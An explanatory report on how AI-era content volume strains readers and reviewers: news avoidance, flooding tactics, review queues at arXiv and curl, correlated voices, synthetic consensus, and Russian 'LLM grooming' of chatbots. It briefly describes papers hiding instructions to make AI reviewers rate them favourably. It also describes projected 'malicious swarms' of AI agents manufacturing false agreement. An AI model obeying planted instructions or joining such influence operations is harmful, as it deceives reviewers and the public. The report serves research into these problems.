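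In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants who used AI tools for academic work described mental strain from processing AI-generated answers and repeatedly checking them. Checking can therefore become a burden even when nobody is trying to mislead the reader. The number who mentioned strain does not show whether they made more mistakes.

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 *Digital News Report*, an annual survey covering dozens of countries, 40% of respondents said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. Among those who avoided it, 39% said that news harmed their mood and 31% said they felt worn out by the amount of it. People who avoid the news some of the time may still follow what matters to them, so these figures don't measure how much knowledge the public has lost.

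In an experiment published in 2020, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left knew less about current events, but they also became less politically polarised and reported slightly better wellbeing. Leaving an information source can therefore be sensible for the individual and still make the public less informed.

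### The cost of constant scepticism about images

Cuihua Shen, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, and a co-author of *Closing the Motivation Gap*, thinks that believing what one saw used to save mental effort, and calls scepticism by default "so inefficient" (Russell, 2026, *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*). She compares online media to a reservoir that a handful of people can spoil for everyone. Platforms may profit from the attention that misinformation attracts, while readers have to do the work of questioning what they see.

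Neither of the two studies that Russell describes measures that cost. *Seeing the Surreal* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 28,000 AI-generated images on Instagram. Even the most photorealistic had implausible physical features, impossible behaviour or fantastical settings. Readers may recognise many such images at a glance, so they could take up attention without requiring much checking. The other study developed a test of media literacy that includes objective questions, because people tend to overestimate their own skill.

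Researchers could measure how much time scepticism takes by showing people genuine photographs, telling half the participants to watch for fakes, and comparing how long the two groups take. If watching for fakes added two seconds to each of 200 pictures a day, it would take nearly seven minutes a day, or about 40 hours a year. If it added a tenth of a second, it would take about two hours a year. Shen's argument is plausible, but how much it matters depends on the time added per picture, which neither study reports.

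Readers who spend a few seconds sharing the result of a check can save time for many others. More than a million people used LinkedIn's new button for reporting low-quality AI content in its first month, which cut that content's reach by 40%, according to Russell. But reports can be wrong, as they were on the Reddit forum whose users judged a third of genuine items to be AI-generated.

### Flooding as a distraction

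Some content takes up attention without giving readers anything to check. *Flooding* is the tactic of filling a channel with material that draws attention away from something else. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) gives the most detailed evidence of it cited here. The paper studies China's covert government commenters, known as the "50 cent party" after a rumoured fee per post. Journalists and most academics had believed that these commenters argued with the government's critics.

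The researchers tested this belief with leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people. The emails, from 2013 and 2014, contained 43,757 posts that commenters had sent in to show they had completed their assignments. Nearly all of the commenters worked for government agencies, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone paid them by the post.

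About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Another 14% praised officials or policies, or made suggestions, without arguing. In a random sample of 200 posts, the researchers found none that argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. The pattern was similar in other counties, where 64% of posts by accounts they identified as likely government commenters were cheerleading.

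The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. highlighting popular posts about the unrest. By 8 p.m. it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream".

King and colleagues scaled up from Zhanggong to estimate that the government fabricated 448 million posts a year across China. About 212 million of them went to commercial sites, where they made up about 1 in 380 of some 80 billion posts. The paper's own figure of 1 in 178 appears to count all 448 million, including those on government sites. A small share of a year's posts can still dominate one forum for an evening. Suppose that 50 of a forum's 200 posts are about a riot. A reader who looks at 20 posts at random will see about five on the riot. If officials add 800 cheerful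 posts, she will see about one.

Cheerful posts that distract a reader from news of a riot need not contain anything false, so they might not change her discernment, her response bias or her trust in the news. A current-events test could detect the harm if it included a question about the riot. Such flooding should work less well on someone who already knows about the riot and searches for more information.

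King and colleagues inferred that the posts were meant to distract, but could not measure how well they worked. The timing supports that inference in the Shanshan case. It is less clear support for the largest burst, more than 18,000 posts about martyrs and veterans around Qingming, the festival when people honour the dead. The researchers note that officials expect more protests around that time, but routine propaganda would probably have covered the same subject.

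The researchers found strong evidence that people wrote these posts without automation. Generative AI would save the Chinese government some labour, but it could make a larger difference to groups that can't order civil servants to post.

### Overload before generative AI

The Zhanggong posts, Simon's essay and most of the rise in news avoidance predate generative AI. The Reuters Institute's figure rose eleven points between 2017 and 2025, but nine of those points came before ChatGPT's release, bringing it to 38% by early 2022. Respondents also avoided the news for reasons that have little to do with its reliability, such as its effect on their mood. Lee's survey followed an assassination attempt on one presidential candidate and the withdrawal of another, which could have tired people even without AI.

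Rising avoidance is therefore no better evidence of AI's effect than the long decline in trust. Researchers would learn more by directly measuring the two quantities in the checking rule. Each year, trained checkers could verify a new random sample of what people see and record how long each item took. This would show whether the share of reliable items had fallen and whether checking had become harder.

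AI may also make checking faster. If a chatbot gave accurate answers and cut a check from 3 minutes to 30 seconds, checking would become worthwhile even in the bottom row of the earlier table, where only 10% of items are reliable. But Simon argued that a new information system relieves people's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A chatbot that replies with a page of claims for the reader to verify can fail to meet that condition, and participants in *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* described much the same problem.

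## Overloaded reviewers: measuring strain on institutions that check information

A scientific archive, a software project or a government office that invites submissions can't stop checking as easily as a reader who runs out of time, because someone has to look at each item before accepting or rejecting it. These institutions also keep better records than readers do, logging when each item arrived, when someone decided on it and what they decided. Researchers can use these records to measure strain without surveys or laboratory experiments.

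Many institutions that check information used to benefit from the effort that writing took, since few people spent a week on a proposal they thought worthless. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, collects evidence on 50 kinds of submission that AI has made easier to produce, including grant proposals, patent applications, insurance claims and letters to elected officials. The evidence is uneven, and he flags claims that are unverified or come from interested parties. In one of the best-supported cases, tailored cover letters became a much weaker signal to employers once AI could write them.

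### How a small rise in submissions causes a long delay

Suppose that reviewers can handle 100 items a week on average, that items arrive at random times, and that some take longer than others. The simplest model in queueing theory then gives the average time from an item's arrival to the decision on it, in weeks:

*average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)*

At 90 arrivals a week, the wait is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. At 99 it is a full week, so 10% more submissions make the wait ten times as long. Above 100 the formula no longer applies, because the backlog keeps growing. With 110 arrivals a week, 520 items would be waiting after a year, which is more than five weeks' work.

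Delays grow this fast because reviewers can't save a quiet week's spare hours for a busy week, and work left unfinished in a busy week carries over to the next. The same growth would add little delay at an institution with more slack. If arrivals rose from 70 a week to 77, the average time would go from about 0.03 weeks to 0.04. An evaluator therefore needs to know how busy reviewers were before the increase as well as how large the increase is.

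Real reviewers differ somewhat from this model because they work late, skim, or take urgent items first. These responses can keep delays from showing in the logs, but they can also cause tiredness or mistakes.

### How a good screen lets in mostly bad items

Suppose a journal's reviewers pass 90% of good submissions and 20% of bad ones. The table shows what happens if the number of good submissions stays at 30 while the number of bad ones increases.

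| | 60 submissions | 300 submissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good submissions | 30 | 30 |
| Good ones that pass | 27 | 27 |
| Bad ones that pass | 6 | 54 |
| Share of passed items that are good | 82% | 33% |

The reviewers are as discerning as before, but two-thirds of what they pass is now bad. For 82% of what they pass to be good again, they would have to let through only about 2% of bad items instead of 20%.

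Good authors lose out too if space is limited. If the journal still has room for only 33 papers and picks them at random from the 81 that passed, it will publish about 11 of the 30 good ones instead of 27.

Submissions can cause this damage without persuading the public of anything. Even an item that every reviewer rejects at a glance takes some of their time and so delays the items behind it.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

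arXiv is a free online archive where researchers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each one meets a basic standard. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. That is growth of about 10% a year for eight years, followed by about 40% a year for two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

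Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI, which arXiv lets authors use as a research tool if they disclose it. The totals don't measure how much of the growth is good research done faster. But Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This could delay other authors' papers by days or weeks.

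On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time, and called the limit a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to about 42,000 that month, but October is a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by less than 1%. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed the growth. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

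The total number of submissions is a poor test of the cap. If Dietterich is right about who takes up moderators' time, stopping a few hundred very demanding submissions could free many hours while barely changing the total. The hours moderators work and the delay to an ordinary paper would be better measures.

Avasthi (2026), in a post drafted with Claude's help, objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science enters the record. She points out that someone using AI tools and laboratory automation can get from a question to a result in days, and that even rejected papers count towards the limit. The limit treats an excellent third paper the same as a worthless one, which is a real drawback, but moderators can apply it without reading the paper.

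arXiv's earlier restrictions involved the same trade. As The Decoder reported, it began to require proof of acceptance elsewhere for review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it started asking new authors for an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. It also threatens a year's suspension for unchecked AI output such as invented references, according to CERN Courier (2026). SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators, as its director Cohen (2026) explains. Rules that exclude whole categories save reviewers a lot of time, but nobody finds out how many good papers they exclude.

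### Better bug reports and more work at curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its security team assesses reports of *vulnerabilities*, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. In September 2025 the team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, wrote the project's founder, Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. On one day in May 2026 it received 18, which two years earlier would have been two months' worth, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of May 18, 2026. His email of October 24, 2026 mentions about ten a day for several days running.

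At first, the problem was junk reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging record were all made up. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg tried asking people to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them publicly, but the reports kept coming. In early 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

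Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that junk reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports kept rising and the strain got worse. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, the same as before AI or slightly higher. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. A reviewer can dismiss a report about an invented function once she sees that the function doesn't exist, but a plausible flaw can take hours or days to understand. In the queue formula, better submissions can therefore reduce capacity. If a junk report takes one hour and a serious one takes six, a team with 60 hours a week can handle 60 junk reports or 10 serious ones.

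The team has responded by limiting what it takes in and by sharing the work:

- It accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026, and postponed a release by two weeks, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*.
- In October it cut the number of code changes that any contributor can have awaiting review to two.
- Since 26 October it has handled minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

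The last change is a spillover because its risk falls on curl's users, most of whom have never seen a bug report.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. In total, 41 of the 45 claims (91%) described something to fix. Three others were not bugs, and following the advice in the last one would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

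The 11% confirmation rate is also hard to compare with the 15–16% from the spring, because the overloaded maintainers had since raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. The lower rate may therefore reflect stricter reviewing as well as worse submissions.

This evidence comes from one maintainer's account of one project. Stenberg asked others in an informal online poll, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. But maintainers who were coping well had less reason to answer.

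### Fact-checkers and public comments

Some campaigns flood the reviewers themselves with content. The research company CheckFirst and the campaign group Reset Tech have tracked a pro-Russian campaign, which they call Operation Overload, that emails false stories to fact-checkers and newsrooms and asks them to investigate. They counted 230 pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the eight months to May 2025, about four times as many a month, and most of the later ones used AI. The campaign sent up to 170,000 emails to some 240 recipients, or around 700 each. A recipient can delete repeated emails in seconds, so the hours that fact-checkers spent on the stories would be a much better measure of harm than the number of emails. Debunking a story can also give it the publicity that the campaign wanted.

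Government agencies face a similar problem when they invite public comments on proposed rules. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. The federal comment website accepted all of them, and they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. Weiss told the agency and withdrew them. People who tried to tell such comments from human ones did no better than guessing.

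An official who spent five minutes on each of Weiss's comments would have needed 83 hours to read them all. One student generated and submitted them in a few days, using a model far weaker than today's. The website could not keep such comments out, but the experiment does not show that they would have changed the decision. Officials are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, and if a thousand comments repeat a few arguments, officials need to answer each argument only once.

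### Four measures of strain

*Backlog* is the number of items awaiting a decision. Dividing it by weekly capacity gives weeks of work, which makes institutions of different sizes comparable. A backlog can change quickly. Stenberg cleared curl's queue one week in September, and in an email of September 13, 2026 he already mentioned half a dozen new reports to assess. Closing submissions also shrinks the visible backlog, though people may hold their reports until the form reopens.

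*Minutes per item* is the time reviewers spend on each submission. Comparing the cost of that time with the cost of producing a submission shows how much more expensive reviewing has become. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, so each finding would cost about 9 cents to generate and $36 to review. The 30-minute figure is an assumption, and Contrast sells security products, but curl's reports take longer than that to review.

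*Error rate at fixed effort* is the share of decisions that reviewers get wrong when they spend a set amount of time on each item. If it rises, the submissions have become harder to judge. If errors rise in everyday work but not at fixed effort, reviewers are probably rushing. Researchers can measure both error rates by mixing items of known quality into the queue, with the institution's agreement.

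When nobody knows the right answer, two groups can review the same items separately to see how often they disagree. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, did this in 2014, and its two committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. This is good evidence that volume alone need not make decisions worse. But NeurIPS could recruit reviewers from the same growing field that was sending it papers, whereas curl's reports have multiplied much faster than its maintainers. A baseline is also necessary, because without the 2014 figure someone could have blamed the 23% on growth in submissions.

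*Good submissions wrongly rejected* are the hardest of the four to count, because institutions rarely look again at what they turned down. Researchers could ask experts to review a random sample of rejected items, with plenty of time for each. They would also have to estimate how many good items were kept out by a cap on submissions or a ban on a topic, since these never appear among the rejections.

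### AI-assisted review

Institutions can also use AI to review. Suppose an institution that can review 100 items a week receives 300, of which 30 are good. An AI screen as accurate as the journal's reviewers in the earlier example would pass 81 of the 300, few enough for people to review.

The quality of the final selection depends on whether people and AI make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, the human reviewers will pass about 24 good items and 11 bad ones, so 69% of the accepted items will be good. If they misjudge exactly the same items, the human reviewers will pass all 81 and the share of good items will stay at 33%. Shared mistakes are more likely if submitters can test their work on a similar model and revise it until it passes. Some authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers directly. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions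 for AI tools to review them favourably.

Two screens reject more good work than one, even if their mistakes are unrelated. In this example, they reject about six of the 30 good items instead of three. Institutions could recover some of these items by letting authors appeal, but each appeal takes a reviewer's time.

AI help can also improve reviews without reducing the backlog. At ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, Thakkar and colleagues gave randomly chosen reviewers AI feedback on their reviews. About 27% of those who received it revised their reviews, which became longer and more informative. The revisions are useful to authors but probably took reviewers more time.

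The most promising uses of AI are those where a computer can check the claim. Many AI-written bug reports now include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, so a maintainer can run it and see whether the fault is real. Deciding whether the fault puts anyone at risk is harder because it depends on how people use the software, and Stenberg finds that AI is still weak at this. A simpler way for submitters to save reviewers time is to write less. AI-written reports to curl run to hundreds of lines, and the project's disclosure policy now includes a request to explain the problem briefly in one's own words.

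The effort that submitting work used to take also kept out people with something worth sending. A researcher who struggles to write in English can now submit a clear paper, and someone who notices a software flaw can now produce a test case that reproduces it, which used to require an expert. Restoring that effort, for example through an endorsement rule or a fee, would keep some of these people out again.

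At curl, the benefit has been large. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by May 2026 reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024. About the same share were confirmed, so the team was fixing several times as many real vulnerabilities. In an email on November 14, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic had since found a high-severity vulnerability that the project would have missed if it had ignored AI-generated reports. Attackers can use the same tools, so they might otherwise have found some of these flaws first. An evaluator who tracked only the confirmed share would have seen almost no change between 2024 and spring 2026, and missed both the extra fixes and the exhaustion that led the team to close for a month.

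## False agreement: measuring the loss of independent voices

Readers who can't check a claim themselves often look at how many other people accept it. Similarly, patients get second opinions, courts use juries, and many newsrooms want two sources before they publish. Agreement is good evidence when people found something out separately, because they are then unlikely to have made the same mistake, but people who all relied on one source share its mistakes.

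Suppose three neighbours tell a resident that her tap water is safe. She was undecided beforehand, and each neighbour is right about such things 70% of the time. If they found out separately, she should now be 93% sure. If all three read the same post, she should be only 70% sure, because the second and third neighbours added no new information.

### How many independent voices a crowd contains

Most crowds fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with the *effective number of independent voices*:

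*effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]*

Here n is the number of voices and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if one person's mistakes give no clue to another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same mistakes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n, because their errors partly cancel. Correlated errors cancel less, so the variance is v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an average with this same variance.

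| Voices | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A thousand voices with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and so would a million. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges that the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between voices.

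Estimating ρ requires questions with known answers, because people may agree by all being right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families how pairs of statements were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement among several chatbots is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among the same number of independent sources.

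Fake accounts can also reduce the information a crowd already had. If ten residents with independent views comment on a proposal, their average carries ten voices' worth of information. If one operator adds 990 accounts that repeat a single view, the average correlation between comments rises to 0.98 and the effective number of independent voices falls to about one. A reader who could recognise the 990 as one voice would still have eleven voices, but a reader who counts every comment equally loses nearly all the information the residents provided.

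### Why agreement can grow while accuracy falls

For numerical estimates, an exact identity separates how wrong individuals are from how much they differ. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

*squared collective error = average squared individual error − diversity*

The collective error is the distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average.

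Suppose a water supply will be unsafe for 10 days, and four residents guess 4, 8, 12 and 20. Their average is 11, so the squared collective error is 1. The average squared individual error is 36 and the diversity is 35. Now all four read a post that puts the figure at 15 days, and each moves halfway towards it. The guesses become 9.5, 11.5, 13.5 and 17.5. The average squared individual error has roughly halved to 17.75, but diversity has fallen to 8.75, and the squared collective error has risen from 1 to 9. A test of individual accuracy would show an improvement, even though the group's average guess is now less accurate.

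Losing diversity isn't always harmful. If the residents had instead moved halfway towards their own average of 11, diversity would have fallen by the same amount, but the collective error would have stayed the same. Adding wild guesses increases diversity but doesn't help, because it also raises individual error. An evaluator should therefore report collective error, average individual error and diversity together.

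In 2011, Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing tested how seeing other people's estimates affects a group's accuracy. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as Switzerland's population density five times in a row, and paid them for accuracy. Among students who saw others' estimates between rounds, guesses converged and confidence grew, but the group did not become more accurate. A later experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that influence can help when everyone in a network has the same number of contacts. The group average improved even as diversity fell, because people with accurate estimates revised them less. Where one person was visible to everybody, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was right. An operator with hundreds of accounts could occupy a similar position without anyone noticing that the accounts were connected.

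### How apparent majorities change beliefs

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged which of several lines matched another in length after hearing actors unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time. Three actors had nearly as much effect as fifteen, and a single dissenter greatly weakened the pressure. If online majorities work similarly, the effect of adding more agreeing voices levels off early, and removing the last dissenting voice may increase conformity more than adding another hundred that agree.

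In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested false approval by giving randomly chosen comments on a real news-discussion site a single up-vote as soon as each was posted. The next reader was 32% more likely to add another, and the comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. But readers mostly corrected false down-votes, so they did not follow every signal they saw.

More recent experiments use AI agents. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, only one did. In the third, one agent disagreed at first and the others joined it later. On factual questions, participants' opinions changed fastest and furthest under unanimous opposition, and their confidence rose quickly. When the agents joined the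 opposition one by one, confidence rose later but lasted, as though evidence had been accumulating.

Those three agents shared a model, so they were worth little more than one independent voice. But unanimous opposition exposed participants to more opposing arguments as well as more voices, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A control group that heard the same arguments from a single agent could help separate them. The measure of opinion change also counted movement in either direction, and some participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted suspected coordination and became more committed to their original views.

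Agents can also change what a group agrees on without trying to persuade anyone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents described an abstract shape to randomly assigned partners over 40 rounds. Groups with 12.5% agents agreed slightly more than all-human groups, those with a third or a half agreed less, and those with 75% agreed about as strongly as all-human groups. The shared descriptions were mostly human analogies, such as a sitting rabbit, in groups with 12.5% agents, but were lists of triangles and squares in groups with 75%.

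The agents had similar starting points because they shared a model, and they changed their wording less than people did. No operator had to coordinate them. The task had no right answer, so this is evidence about whose ideas prevail rather than about accuracy. Measuring only the strength of agreement would not have revealed that the consensus had shifted from people's ideas to the agents'.

### AI personas and synthetic consensus

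*Synthetic consensus* is the appearance that many people agree, produced by a single operator or source. Schroeder and colleagues argue that groups of AI agents could produce it far better than older bots, which repeated the same text on a schedule. The adaptive agents described earlier would form what they call a malicious swarm, pursuing a shared goal in varied language across several platforms with little supervision. They could plant one view in several unconnected communities and like each other's posts, so that the view seemed widely supported. Real people would then shift toward what they took for the prevailing opinion and pass it on.

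Parts of this are documented. Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US, laboratory evidence that language models can change firmly held beliefs, and research on a propaganda site that used AI to publish more without losing credibility. The swarm itself and its effect on what people think others believe are projections. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) write in a follow-up about Africa, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect operations run by people using AI tools to come before autonomous ones.

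The follow-up also describes how false agreement can matter even where few people see it. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but journalists, politicians and election monitors are heavily overrepresented among them. If they treat social media as a measure of public opinion, they may pass on a false impression of what most people think in radio programmes and policy debates, without the clues that might have exposed it.

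Researchers could measure synthetic consensus directly as the gap between perceived and actual agreement:

*misperception = share people think agree − share who do agree*

Suppose a poll finds that 40% of a town opposes a new reservoir. Residents who have seen a thread full of fake comments put the figure at 65% on average, while a control group puts it at 45%. The comments then account for 20 points of the first group's 25-point error, since the control group is also off by 5. Researchers should separately ask what residents themselves think of the reservoir, because people can misjudge their neighbours without changing their own minds. Those who keep their views may still stay silent if they believe they are outnumbered.

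### Language models that count copies

Language models increasingly summarise sources for people, so repeated content reaches models as well as human readers. Ordinary news already contains many copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the matches they inspected came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication, though about a fifth were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages.

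They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows how many each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 treated copies as confirmation, and telling them about the common source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the claims when a note disclosed the common source, but without the note it accepted all 80 when the three reports used different wording. Llama and phi4 are small models, and newer systems may do better. The models also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were their only evidence.

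More copies did not always have a larger effect. phi4 accepted 90% of the claims after three copies but only 50% after ten, partly because some of its answers ran past the length limit. An evaluation that tested only ten copies would have underestimated how easily repetition sways phi4.

One remedy is to show the model a single report from each group of copies. In a test with real articles, this cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%, and lowered the share of truths it accepted by 2.4 percentage points. But the text-matching software found none of the copies that AI had reworded. A second method, which checks whether a report names any new people, places or organisations, caught most of these but worked less well when the rewrites included invented details. Metales and colleagues have no solution for separate sources that agree to tell the same lie without copying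 each other.

### The Pravda network and the dispute over chatbots

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media and friendly influencers, according to research by the company NewsGuard, reported in Axios's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard counted about 150 sites in the network. A copy of its report in the AI Incident Database cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

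These articles can enter a model's training data or reach a chatbot's answers when it searches the web. Evidence that they have influenced models through training is limited. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release has roughly 2 billion items, but Pravda's share of the items on an obscure topic may be much larger than its share of the whole.

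A model doesn't necessarily learn archived content. DFRLab got a Llama model to reproduce a Russian state media article almost word for word, but could not do the same with another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 archived pages. Most articles from the Pravda network postdate that model's training, so the network's effect on models is unknown. Developers can also exclude the network from training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for a European model.

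The main dispute concerns web search. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in 33% of answers, and attributed this to deliberate seeding, often called "LLM grooming". Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for using obscure ones. They blame *data voids*, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. When they put 13 questions to four chatbots, 5% of the 416 answers supported disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites. Nearly all the Pravda citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories.

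Later studies help to explain the gap between 5% and 33%. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated them in about 70% of answers. But Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 48%. A study by the think tank Demos used "lurid" stories from a different, sanctioned Russian outlet. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers treated the outlet's material in a way that could serve propaganda, while 52% rejected or debunked the false claims. The rate depends heavily on which questions researchers ask, and none of these studies sampled what people ordinarily ask.

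The pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found is real, but it doesn't rule out seeding, because seeding and data voids can be parts of the same explanation. An operator who wanted to influence chatbots would have the best chance on subjects that nobody else covers, and could create such subjects by inventing events. In one question, GDI asked whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian village, which GDI says had not happened. Mainstream outlets seldom report that an event did not occur, so the only pages about the supposed capture were Russian.

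*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), the largest study cited here, fits neither explanation well. It covers 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI search assistants. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda made up only 1% of those citations. Most went to open Russian state media and institutions, usually on well-covered topics, and the rate did not rise before the vote. The answers were generally factual. At least for this election, how the assistants choose sources in each language seems to have mattered more than covert flooding.

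Counting citations may also miss claims that spread through other sites. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the sites almost disappeared from the results, but 13 of 34 answers still agreed with the claims, compared with 10 before the block. These numbers are too small to show whether agreement really changed. A better experiment would use a closed test version of the web and separately vary the number of seeded pages and the amount of reliable coverage.

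### Inferring coordination from statistics

Outside such experiments, researchers rarely know who runs an account, so they look for behaviour that is so similar that independent people would be unlikely to produce it. If two accounts each shared 20 links in a week, picked at random from 10,000, they would have about 0.04 links in common on average, and it would be very hard to explain eight by chance.

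Real people don't pick links at random, so the comparison has to allow for popular stories, shared interests and time zones. It also has to allow for the number of pairs compared. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a one-in-a-million coincidence should turn up around 50 times. Researchers therefore put more weight on groups of accounts that match repeatedly and in several kinds of behaviour. Similarity among web pages can provide related evidence about publishers.

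Even a perfect test of this kind detects dependence, not fakery. Members of a union may post the same slogan within an hour because an organiser emailed it to them. Fans, congregations and protesters do similar things, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots activity often comes in bursts. AI writing tools add to the problem because people who use them to overcome a language barrier may sound alike. A swarm that varied its language and timing could look less coordinated than the union.

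Genuine campaigns probably also outnumber fake ones, so most accusations could be false, as with suspected AI images. If 20 of 1,000 campaigns are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 18 fake campaigns and 49 genuine ones. A platform that removed every flagged campaign would mostly silence genuine movements, so platforms would do better to treat a flag as a reason to investigate who controls the accounts.

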